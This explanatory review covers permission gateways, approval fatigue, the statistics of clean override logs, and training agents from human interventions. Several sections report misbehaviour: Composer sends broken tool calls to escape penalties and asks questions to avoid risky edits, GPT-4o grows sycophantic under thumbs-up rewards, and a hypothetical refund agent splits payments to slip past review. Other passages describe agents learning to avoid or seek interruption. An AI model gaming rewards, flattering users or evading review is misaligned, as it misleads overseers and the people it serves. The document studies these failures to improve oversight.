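Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A tolerance of 0 means a 50% chance of approval, 1 means 84%, and 2 means 98%. The gateway can't observe f, so it starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values, and updates it after each answer. For a new action with estimated tolerance μ and variance σ², the predicted chance of approval is approximately

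p̂ = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Uncertainty moves this prediction towards 50%. Suppose the gateway allows any action predicted above 95%. An action with μ = 2 and σ² = 0.25 gets 96% and runs. Another action with the same μ but σ² = 3, because few similar actions have come up before, gets 84% and goes to a person. The gateway blocks actions below a second, lower threshold. A tool with no history starts between the thresholds, so its first actions also go to a person.

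Ou measures how similar two cases are by multiplying scores for action, context and time, so they count as similar only if they are close in all three. Approving a write to a project's source folder therefore raises the estimate for writing to its test folder, and refusing to drop a database table lowers the estimate for emptying one. The time score is e^(−|t − t′|/λ), which falls to 37% for an answer given λ decisions ago. Ou included it because people's tolerance changes as a project goes on.

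No public dataset follows one person's decisions over a long project, so Ou tested the gateway on a simulated person. This person's trust grew with experience, collapsed at decision 750 and then recovered. The simulation included 18 tools, eight levels of sensitivity and seven kinds of task, and Ou ran it six times with 1,500 decisions each time. In the stretch used to set the thresholds, the gateway decided 68% of actions by itself, and 97.3% of those decisions agreed with the simulated person's tolerance. The false-allow rate was 2.4%. In the final stretch, with the thresholds fixed, agreement was 99.7%, compared with about 70% for a version that learned about each tool separately.

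Most of the improvement came from the similarity scores. The gateway was right 98.7% of the time about writing to a test folder it had never asked about, compared with 66.7% without the scores. Ou also counts 508 questions over the 940 decisions in the two stretches, a little over half as many as if the gateway had asked every time. That is a useful reduction, but the reported escalation rates for the same stretches are only 32% and 36% of actions, which would imply fewer questions.

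The rule for choosing questions, which asks where the answer is most uncertain so that the gateway learns faster, did worse than asking at random. With the same number of questions, asking at random located the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions slightly better (78.4% against 76.5%), though the gap is small compared with the variation between runs. The targeted rule also did worse in a second experiment, by 3.3 percentage points when the person's trust never collapsed and by 0.4 when it did. Ou's explanation is that once the gateway becomes confident about a kind of action, it never asks about it again, so it can't detect that the person has changed their mind. Giving old answers less weight doesn't by itself make the gateway ask again.

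### Hedwig

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a working coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in with a developer. The program first checks every proposed action against hard constraints, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", which it enforces regardless of the model's output. Actions that pass go to a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of 13 features into a score between 0 and 1. The features include the size of the change, how much of the code it could affect, whether it involves security, earlier approvals and denials of similar actions, and the model's confidence. The weights start as the designers' guesses and change slightly after each of the developer's decisions.

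Hedwig runs an action silently if it scores above 0.90. If the score is between 0.20 and 0.90, Hedwig still runs the action but lists it in a summary for the developer to inspect afterwards. It stops and asks the developer only when the score is below 0.20. If the score is roughly a probability of approval, Hedwig can therefore run an action the developer would probably refuse. That may be tolerable for a code edit, which is easy to undo, but Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether a change is reversible.

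Hedwig also uses the developer's overall approval rate. If the developer has approved at least 90% of past actions, Hedwig infers a preference for fewer check-ins and stops asking for approval of low-risk plans. Plans that touch security-sensitive files still need approval. The average Claude Code user's approval rate is well above this threshold, and a developer who approves everything without reading it would also meet it.

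Using the model's own confidence is also questionable. In an exercise with three invented developers (one cautious, one permissive and one mixed), training increased the weight on confidence for all three. An agent that overstates its confidence would therefore face less review. A design from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, seems more sensible because it compares stated confidence with past accuracy and doubles the penalty for overconfident failures.

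In the same exercise, the weight on risky types of change moved in the opposite direction to what one would expect. For the cautious developer, who refuses changes to a program's public interface, it moved towards automatic approval. For the permissive developer, who accepts such changes, it moved towards asking first. Shukla and colleagues may have described the sign the wrong way round, or other features may have absorbed the effect. Either way, a developer would struggle to tell from these weights whether Hedwig had learned correctly.

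The evaluation is very small. Shukla and colleagues generated 20 decisions each for a cautious and a permissive developer and trained on each set three times, which adds no information. Hedwig then did two routine tasks involving 11 file changes, once per developer. A language model acting as judge classified four of the changes as ones the cautious developer would want to be asked about, and none as ones the permissive developer would.

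| | Check-ins for the cautious developer | Needed check-ins caught | Check-ins for the permissive developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Claude Code with written instructions | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |

Hedwig was safer for the cautious developer and more annoying for the permissive one. There was only one run of each, so the difference could easily be luck. The invented developers also never got tired or approved something by mistake. Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative and plan a study with real users.

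### Predicting who will share what

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, uses real people's decisions about a narrower problem, whether an agent may pass a piece of personal data to a tool. The researchers recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by answering requests, such as whether it could use their passport details to book a trip. To predict a person's decisions, they gave a language model that person's earlier answers and some background, such as age group and attitude to privacy, and added confident predictions drawn from people with similar histories.

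The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Always sharing would have been correct 69% of the time, the proportion of approvals in the dataset. With no history for a person, the model scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always sharing, but one to four earlier answers from that person raised its accuracy to 77.7%. It would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused. Accepting only its most confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

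The real task is harder than this test. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for that one time, but the researchers tested the model only on the "always" and "never" answers. Those made up about 45% of all answers, so the test excluded the majority, in which people wanted to be asked again.

The model was also least accurate about some of the most sensitive data. It was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. Most of its mistakes about payment details were refusing something the person would have allowed, which is better than sharing data against their wishes. But it would have shared 28.6% of the employment details that people wanted to withhold.

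### Approval as evidence of safety

All of these scores measure agreement with a person. In Ou's simulation, a "false allow" is an action the simulated person would have refused, whether or not it would have done harm.

People often approve things that a task doesn't need. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants agreed to share unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task required it, and still did so 38% of the time when they correctly thought it unnecessary. A system that predicted their decisions perfectly would share the same unnecessary data. In the group that wrote rules, people had also approved most of the overreach by Yan's simulated assistant, so a system trained on those approvals would learn to overreach.

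The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands. If Ou's gateway modelled the testers perfectly and allowed anything with at least an 85% chance of approval, it would run those commands without asking. Raising the threshold to 95% would help at first, but the testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Approvals may also become less informative over time. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful about requests, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Ou's time score gives the most weight to recent answers, which are most likely to come from someone who has stopped reading. Salerno and colleagues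 conclude that repeatedly clicking "allow" shouldn't by itself count as evidence that the user wants the system to make that decision in future.

A denial is much stronger evidence than an approval. Suppose reviewers refuse 13.6% of bad actions and 2% of good ones. A denial then multiplies the odds that an action is bad by 6.8, while an approval reduces them by only 12%. It would take about 15 independent approvals to cancel out one denial. With reviewers like these, a system that counts approvals and denials equally would loosen its permission rules far too quickly.

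Approval models can still learn whether a developer minds the agent installing packages or creating new files, because those decisions depend mostly on the developer's preference. It makes sense to combine an approval model with a separate check for harm, and to let an action run without review only if the developer would probably approve it and the check finds nothing dangerous.

### How a clean record justifies looser rules

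A permission rule learned from reviews determines which actions people will review next. This can create a loop:

1. Reviewers repeatedly approve a kind of action, so the system starts to allow it.
2. The action now runs without review.
3. When it goes wrong, nobody is there to deny it, so the log gains no override.
4. The record looks clean, and the system or its owner takes that as a reason to allow more.

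Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands a week, of which 20 are harmful, and reviewers catch 13.6% of the harmful ones they see. The table shows what happens as the system allows more commands without review, assuming harmful commands are equally common among those it allows and those it sends for review.

| Commands reviewed per week | Harmful commands denied | Harmful commands that run |
|---|---|---|
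| 1,000 | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 19.9 |

In the last row, reviewers stop a harmful command about once every 18 weeks, but the agent's proposals are as dangerous as before and slightly more harm gets through. Anyone who looked only at the weekly count of denials would wrongly think the agent had improved enormously.

The loop continues only while the harm goes unnoticed. People usually notice a command that breaks the build, and Hedwig runs the project's tests on approved changes and counts earlier failures when it scores new changes. But a leaked password or a wrongly edited customer record may go unnoticed for months. The loop would also speed up if the log counted automatic matches as human approvals.

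Many people already loosen permission rules by hand. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing shell commands by June 2026, and that this share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If these are also percentages of all active users, almost everyone who had written a rule allowing shell commands had written one of these two broad kinds.

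These figures don't prove that the loop is operating. Users may have become more trusting partly because the models improved, and some were surely working where nothing important could break. But *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, 2026) describes how fatigue could produce the same pattern. Tired users grant lasting permission for a whole tool, which later covers riskier uses nobody has considered. For example, someone tired of approving each file read might permanently allow the file tool, which may also let it delete files.

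Asking people to approve every action can drive them to switch review off. Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at the software company Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely. Suppose a looser rule exempts actions that include 20% of the harmful ones. If constant prompting would otherwise lead people to turn off review in more than 20% of sessions, and those sessions are no safer than the rest, reviewers would catch more harmful actions under the looser rule. People could plausibly turn off review that often, since a quarter of Claude Code sessions already start without prompts, although Anthropic doesn't say how many of those users were tired of being asked.

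People who stop approving each action may still watch the agent in other ways. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which interprets this as a deliberate move from approving actions to monitoring them. Interruptions are overrides too, so a system that learns from them would still receive some evidence about allowed actions. However, interruptions work best when a mistake develops slowly while someone is watching, and a deletion can finish before anyone has read the command.

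### How many clean cases are enough

If n reviewed cases contain no errors, the highest error rate p that is compatible with them, at one-sided 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. Sixty clean cases therefore show only that the error rate is below about 5%. To show that it is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000.

This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share s of them, errors appear in the log at a rate of ps, and the limit on p becomes about 3/(ns).

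| Share of errors noticed | Limit on the error rate after 60 clean cases | Clean cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Clean cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 89% | 5.5% | 340 | 3,400 |
| 13.6% | 36% | 2,200 | 22,000 |
| 5% | 97% | 6,000 | 60,000 |

The 89% row is for Anthropic's classifier and the 13.6% row is for the human testers, both on obviously dangerous commands. With reviewers like the testers, 60 approvals in a row are compatible with more than a third of the actions being bad. Checking for subtler errors would presumably take even more cases.

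Waiting for a long enough clean run and then loosening the rule is also a mistake. If an action goes wrong 5% of the time and reviewers notice every error, it will produce 60 clean cases in a row after about 410 attempts on average. A system that tracks many kinds of action and loosens the rule for each one when it reaches 60 will eventually do so for some error-prone ones. The team should fix the number of cases in advance or use a statistical test designed for repeated looks at the data.

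All of these numbers depend on the assumptions that cases are independent, that each has the same chance of error, and that future cases will come from the same mix. Cases in agents' logs often aren't independent, because one session can contain a hundred nearly identical commands. A common correction divides the total number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per session and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same session. With 3,000 cases in 30 sessions and a correlation of 0.1, the log is equivalent to about 275 independent cases. The limit on the error rate is then about 1.1%, not 0.1%.

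Reviewers' mistakes have to be independent too. If nobody on the team recognises a certain kind of data leak, s is zero for that kind of leak, and even a million clean approvals would be no evidence that the agent avoids it.

### Keeping a loosened rule open to correction

Once a rule takes effect, the most direct way to keep learning about it is to re-check a random sample of the actions it allows. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 allowed commands a week and an expert carefully checks 20 of them. If the error rate rises to 5%, the expert has a 64% chance of finding an error in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. An ordinary reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors would need about 22 weeks to reach 95%, so an extra prompt on the usual screen is a poor substitute for the expert's check.

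Re-checking can reveal large problems quickly, but it can't confirm that an error rate is very low. At 20 checks a week, collecting 3,000 cases would take almost three years. The team can use the audit weights described earlier to estimate the total number of errors. It should check irreversible actions before they run. In a system like Ou's gateway, random questions would also cover the kinds of action that the model treats as settled, which the gateway's own rule for choosing questions always skips.

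*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research and open-source systems and five commercial agents. It found that most of the commercial agents give users continuing control over permissions, but few of the research and open-source systems let users edit or revoke permissions they have already granted. Hedwig is an exception because it lets a developer withdraw trust from one topic, such as changes to the public interface, without erasing everything else it has learned.

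Someone has to remember that a permission exists before they can revoke it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code keeps saved approvals in a personal settings file that isn't committed to the shared project, so colleagues reviewing the project won't see them. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow any code to run, but it leaves them in the file, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

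It seems reasonable to end a permission after a fixed time, so that forgotten rules don't stay in force, and earlier if the agent's model changes or the project starts handling more sensitive data. But if the renewal request looks like any other prompt, people will probably approve it just as readily. A better request would list what the rule has allowed since the last renewal and include the results of any re-checks. Ou's time score makes permissions expire gradually. The gateway's confidence falls as old answers lose weight, and it may eventually prompt the user again. How soon this happens depends on λ, and recent approvals of similar actions could postpone it indefinitely.

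A mistaken approval does less harm when it covers only a narrow range of later actions. OpenCode, a coding agent examined in *Harness Engineering* (2026), parses each command and uses a dictionary of about 130 entries to decide how broadly an "always allow" should apply. If a user always allows a "git commit" command, for example, OpenCode allows later commands that begin with "git commit" but not every git command. Li's system, ConLeash, similarly reuses an approval only within a defined boundary and asks again when a call crosses it.

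Even these rules can be too wide. Under the same scheme, allowing "git push", which uploads code, would also allow "git push --force", which can overwrite colleagues' work. But narrower rules leave fewer past cases to support each one. If a team has 3,000 clean cases divided evenly among 130 kinds of command, each kind has about 23. Even with perfect reviewers, that is only enough to put its error rate below 12%. Ou's similarity scores would let cases of one kind count as evidence about similar kinds, but two commands that people approve equally often may not be equally dangerous.

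The pace of loosening matters because bad news can arrive late. If a bank takes 60 days to report a disputed payment and the system relaxes its limit every week, it will relax the limit eight more times before the company learns of a dispute caused by the first change. A company could wait for the results of each change before making the next, and at most double the number of unreviewed actions each time. It shouldn't have to wait to tighten a limit, since one serious error may be reason enough. Systems that award points for good behaviour also need to count failures more heavily than successes. If each success earns one point and each failure loses 100, an action that fails 0.5% of the time will still gain points in the long run. A team that wants a failure rate below 0.1% has to subtract about 1,000 points for each failure.

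When the loss from a bad action is large enough compared with the cost of review, no realistic history of approvals could justify removing review. Let p be the probability that an action is bad, s the probability that a reviewer catches a bad action, L the loss from one bad action, and c the cost of one review. Review prevents an average loss of psL per action, so it is worthwhile when psL is greater than c. Since n clean cases limit ps to about 3/n, they can justify dropping review only if n is at least 3L/c. This threshold doesn't depend on s, because reviewers who catch fewer bad actions provide weaker evidence but also prevent less loss.

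For a $200 refund and a $5 review, 120 clean cases would be enough. If a bad command could cause a $1 million loss and approving it takes 50 cents' worth of someone's time, the team would need six million clean cases. The team will never collect that many, so a person should set the rule for such commands, and approvals shouldn't be able to change it. If reviewers catch too little to justify their cost, the team needs a better check on those commands.

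Hedwig's hard constraints work this way, since they come before the learned score. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then rules that require asking, then rules that allow. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* explains that a rule denying all commands for Amazon's cloud therefore blocks even a command that a narrower rule allows. An organisation can put such rules in managed settings, which individual users can't override. Auto mode also has a category of hard denials, which covers actions such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation. The classifier should never approve these actions, even at the user's request, but the user can still leave auto mode or run the command personally.

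A fixed constraint works only if the system recognises the actions it covers. Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's description and labels the types of action it performs, such as spending money or deleting something, and then simulated a "never" rule for each type. The classifier failed to block 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because the classifier gave high confidence scores to most of its mistakes. For the worst actions, removing the means of carrying them out is safer. An agent without credentials for the production database can't delete it, even if the classifier mislabels the command.

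## Training an agent on human interventions

Permission rules determine what happens to an action after the agent proposes it. Training the agent on its log can change what it proposes, so that reviewers have fewer mistakes to catch. But an agent can learn several lessons from the same correction, and the company may not want all of them.

Suppose the refund agent proposes paying $400 for a damaged phone. The reviewer notices that the customer's photograph came from the internet, cancels the payment and asks for an original. An agent that copies the correction learns to ask for an original photograph. An agent that learns to avoid the situation checks photographs before it offers a refund. An agent that learns only to avoid correction might split the claim into five payments of $80, because the company issues payments that small without review. In all three cases, the override log would show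 no denial.

### Copying the correction

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains an agent to reproduce recorded human actions. It works badly on long tasks, because a small mistake takes the agent into situations the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. On average, it will spend about 5 of its first 100 steps off course, but about 19 of its first 200, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of steps spent off course.

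Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, describe how later methods reduce this problem. DAgger, published in 2011, lets the agent act and then asks an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. The agent learns how to recover, and its errors grow only in proportion to the length of the task. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert watches and takes over when something goes wrong, which is closer to how people supervise agents at work:

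1. Train the agent to copy the actions in a dataset.
2. Run the agent while an expert watches.
3. Whenever the expert takes over, add the situation and the expert's action to the dataset.
4. Repeat.

An agent trained this way tends to be only as good as the corrections. People who steer robots remotely often correct them clumsily, and *ROVE* (2026) warns that humanoid robots trained to imitate their operators can learn hesitant, inefficient or even mistaken movements. If the training also treats reviewers' approvals as examples to copy, the agent can learn from mistaken approvals too. The testers in Anthropic's experiment would have supplied about six approved dangerous commands for every one they stopped.

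### Learning from when people step in

Luo and colleagues observe that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver might slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, but it would do better to avoid getting so close.

RLIF learns from the timing of the intervention. It gives a reward of −1 to the agent's last action before the person takes over and 0 to every other action. It then applies reinforcement learning, which searches for the behaviour with the highest total reward. Nobody has to define success, and the person's corrections don't have to be good.

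The timing does have to be informative. In the model behind RLIF, a person usually intervenes (95% of the time, for example) if

Q(s, person's action) > Q(s, agent's action) + δ

and rarely does so otherwise. Q(s, a) is the person's estimate of how well things will turn out after action a in situation s, and δ is how much worse the agent's action must be before the person bothers to step in. The person's judgement can be better than their skill, as when a passenger who can't drive notices that the car is too close to a cyclist. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible one. For RLIF the limit depends on whichever is better, the person's judgement or their skill. For imitation it depends on their skill alone.

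They tested RLIF on simulated robots with simulated experts of varying ability. A score of 100 matches a strong reference expert.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
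| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With the weakest experts, RLIF scored between two and nine times as high as HG-DAgger. The timing of interventions mattered more for walking than for hopping. In walking, random interventions by a weak expert cut the score from 103 to 19. In hopping, the score with random interventions was 75, which suggests that some of the improvement came from elsewhere, perhaps the data used to start training. Copying the expert can also work well if the expert is good. With the best expert, a version of HG-DAgger with random interventions scored 113 on walking, slightly more than RLIF.

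In these simulations the experts intervened according to the rule that RLIF assumes, so the results provide little evidence about real people. Luo and colleagues also had a human operator supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes in total, the arm succeeded every time at fitting a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

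This is good evidence that a robot can learn a short physical task from the timing of a person's interventions. The operator watched the arm continuously and could see when it was going wrong, which is quite different from reviewing an agent's commands. Reviewers who deny 13.6% of bad actions and 2% of good ones would still penalise bad actions nearly seven times as often as good ones, so the signal might be useful even when reviewers are often inattentive. But if no reviewer recognises a certain kind of data leak, RLIF never penalises it.

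### When the penalty falls on the wrong step

In this example, a self-driving car approaches a stopped lorry. The last column shows the total reward from each second onwards, with each later second given 90% of the weight of the one before.

| Second | What happens | Reward | Total from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car drives normally | 0 | −0.73 |
| 2 | The car stays behind the lorry, although the next lane is free | 0 | −0.81 |
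| 3 | The car keeps its speed | 0 | −0.90 |
| 4 | The car brakes, too late to stop in time | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | The safety driver takes over and swerves | | |

The penalty applies to the braking, which was the car's most sensible action. The car's mistake was staying in the lane at second 2.

Reinforcement learning can trace the penalty back to the decision that led to it if the trips are varied enough. Suppose that on other trips the car changed lanes at second 2 and the driver never took over. Changing lanes then has a total of 0, against −0.81 for staying, so training favours changing lanes. At second 4, the driver takes over whether or not the car brakes, so both choices score −1 and training does not discourage braking.

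If a self-driving car always stayed in its lane, the override log can't show that changing lanes would have helped. Training on the log could even make the car more dangerous. If drivers take over more often when the car brakes late than when it carries on, because the braking alerts them, the car will learn not to brake.

Real interventions make this harder. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses how people intervene in robot manipulation and finds that earlier methods make assumptions that don't match the data. A person may well wait until the robot has clearly stopped making progress, long after the action that caused the trouble. Similarly, a coding agent might misread a configuration file at step 3 without anyone objecting until step 40.

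*Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) deals with this for agents that use software tools. It sorts actions into new errors, missed chances to correct an earlier error, inherited consequences of an earlier error, and successful corrections. It judges each action only by what the agent could see at the time, so a reasonable step doesn't count as an error just because the outcome was bad. In the driving example, staying in the lane would be a new error and keeping the same speed would be a missed correction. The late braking would be an inherited consequence and would deserve no blame.

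Another mistake is to reward or punish the whole trip for how it ends. Suppose the driver swerves and then hands back control. If the car arrives safely, rewarding the whole trip would reinforce staying behind the lorry. If the car crashes later, penalising the whole trip would punish the driver's swerve. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) applies the reward or penalty for the outcome only to the stretch after the person returns control, and uses the person's actions as examples to copy.

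### Robots trained with less human help

Many methods now combine these lessons. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is an early example for driving. Its method penalised the situations in which a person took over and also trained the car to copy what the person did. It gave more weight to corrections that the car estimated to be better than the action it had planned, because a tired or unskilled person's guidance can make the car drive worse.

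*BEE* (2026) refines how a robot copies human corrections by learning how consistently people correct each part of its movement. Where the corrections agree, the robot stays close to them, and where they vary, it has more freedom to find its own solution. The method averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. The same idea could work for an agent that handles refunds. If reviewers always reduce a certain kind of payment but reword the letters in different ways, the company would train the agent on the amounts and not on the wording.

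*Q-OIL* does nearly the opposite of RLIF. It gives a bonus to actions taken during an intervention, on the optimistic assumption that they are worth trying. This could teach the robot to get into trouble so that someone will help, so the method stops the bonus from spreading to steps outside the intervention. The bonus also has less influence as people intervene less.

Other researchers are automating the supervisor. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a module to decide when to interrupt a robot and how to recover, with an objective that includes a penalty for human help. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) let this module keep learning as the robot improves. They compared four methods on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel.

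| Method | Average success | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL (a person supervises throughout) | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

For the other 99.2%, the robot had help from two automatic helpers in UniIntervene++. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other runs programmed movements. Lin and colleagues point out that success with help doesn't show what the robot has learned, so they regularly make it work without the helpers for a short stretch. If it passes several of these tests in a row, the next stretch is longer. A company should be similarly careful with a falling override rate, since a new filter may be stopping the agent's mistakes before a reviewer sees them.

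### Learning to avoid or seek interruption

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a craft that has to land. It can avoid interventions by landing well or by never going near the ground. Few bad strategies escape correction when people intervene often and for clear reasons, but many do when the only signal is an emergency stop, and RLIF's performance declines as the signal weakens. The proposed remedy, RIFT, also starts from an existing policy and provably improves on it. For a refund agent, the equivalent of never landing would be telling every customer that they don't qualify, because reviewers would then have no refunds to deny.

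An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions that nobody meant as penalties. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. A job outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner considers the outside work more important.

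The same process can make a robot seek interruption. If a person who takes over usually finishes the job, and the robot is rewarded for it, the robot may learn to get stuck so that someone takes over.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on a small detail of the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move it towards one of these targets:

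Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is the weight given to future rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, while Sarsa uses the action actually taken there, even if a person forced it.

In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two routes. The safe route pays 0.9 at every step and has no interruptions. The other pays 1 at every step, but leads to a place where an interruption forces an action that pays nothing. With γ at 0.5, the safe route is worth 1.8 and the other is worth 2 without interruptions. If a learner that knows these values takes the second route and a person interrupts it, the forced action is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Q-learning doesn't use the forced action's value in its update, so it still computes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for the route. Sarsa does use it and computes 1 + 0.5 × 1 =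 1.5. If interruptions happen at least half the time, Sarsa will settle on the safe route and so avoid them.

Sarsa is easy to fix. After an interruption, the modified version uses an action the agent would have chosen, instead of the forced one.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and the agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often. The reward must already be correct. The chance that pressing the stop button works must also start below 100% and rise towards it, because an agent that people always stop in some situation would never explore that situation. A stop button that sometimes fails might be acceptable for a warehouse robot, but not for an agent with access to a production database. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, the family that includes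 most reinforcement learning for language models, can be made safe in this way.

Orseau and Armstrong's goal seems to conflict with RLIF, which deliberately teaches an agent to avoid interruption. They assume that the reward already describes the task, so the agent has nothing to learn from interruptions. Luo and colleagues have no other reward, so they treat an interruption as the best available evidence of a mistake. Real logs contain both kinds of interruption. A user may stop a coding agent because it is editing the wrong file or because it is time to go home, and only the first should count against the agent, which is a strong reason to record why someone intervened.

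Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted sessions is also likely to bias the learner. For example, if people step in whenever a risky shortcut is about to fail, deleting those sessions leaves a record in which the shortcut always works.

### Training Composer on users' responses

Something similar happened to Composer, a programming model made by the company Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains it on the responses of people who are using it for real work. Each cycle takes about five hours:

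1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The speed matters because each version learns almost entirely from its own behaviour, which avoids much of the reweighting needed to learn from an older policy's log. In a comparison on live users doing real work, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting levels or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much users would have noticed.

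The training also produced two faults. One involved the tools Composer calls to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to send broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received a penalty for them.

An agent could learn to make broken calls even if its developers discard all examples of them. Each penalty for a failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely, so the alternatives become more likely. Broken calls are among those alternatives, and training never penalises them because it doesn't include the discarded examples.

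Discarding the examples with broken calls would also make the agent's record look better. Suppose an agent can complete only 20 of 100 hard tasks, and it sends broken calls on 70 of the 80 it would fail. Discarding those 70 leaves 20 successes and 10 failures, a success rate of 67% when the true rate is 20%. This is the selective labels problem again, except that the agent's own action now determines which outcomes are missing. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as failures.

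The other fault was that Composer learned to ask for clarification when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one scores -1 and a question scores 0. Asking then scores higher on average than any edit with less than a 50% chance of success, even if the request is obvious. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if the company hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. An agent that asks instead of editing also gives users fewer edits to reject, so its override count can fall while it becomes less useful. This is a risk for any organisation that makes fewer overrides a target.

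Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of exploitation is harder to get away with among live users than in a simulated test, because live users are trying to get something done. That seems right for broken tool calls, which users notice, but less convincing when the user likes the bad behaviour.

### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

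An extra reward can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is a weighted average of the two, the honest answer scores higher as long as the ratings have less than 40% of the weight. Above 40%, the flattering answer scores higher.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none tested for sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up ratings used to train the update, so they were poorly suited to showing that the ratings were misleading. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

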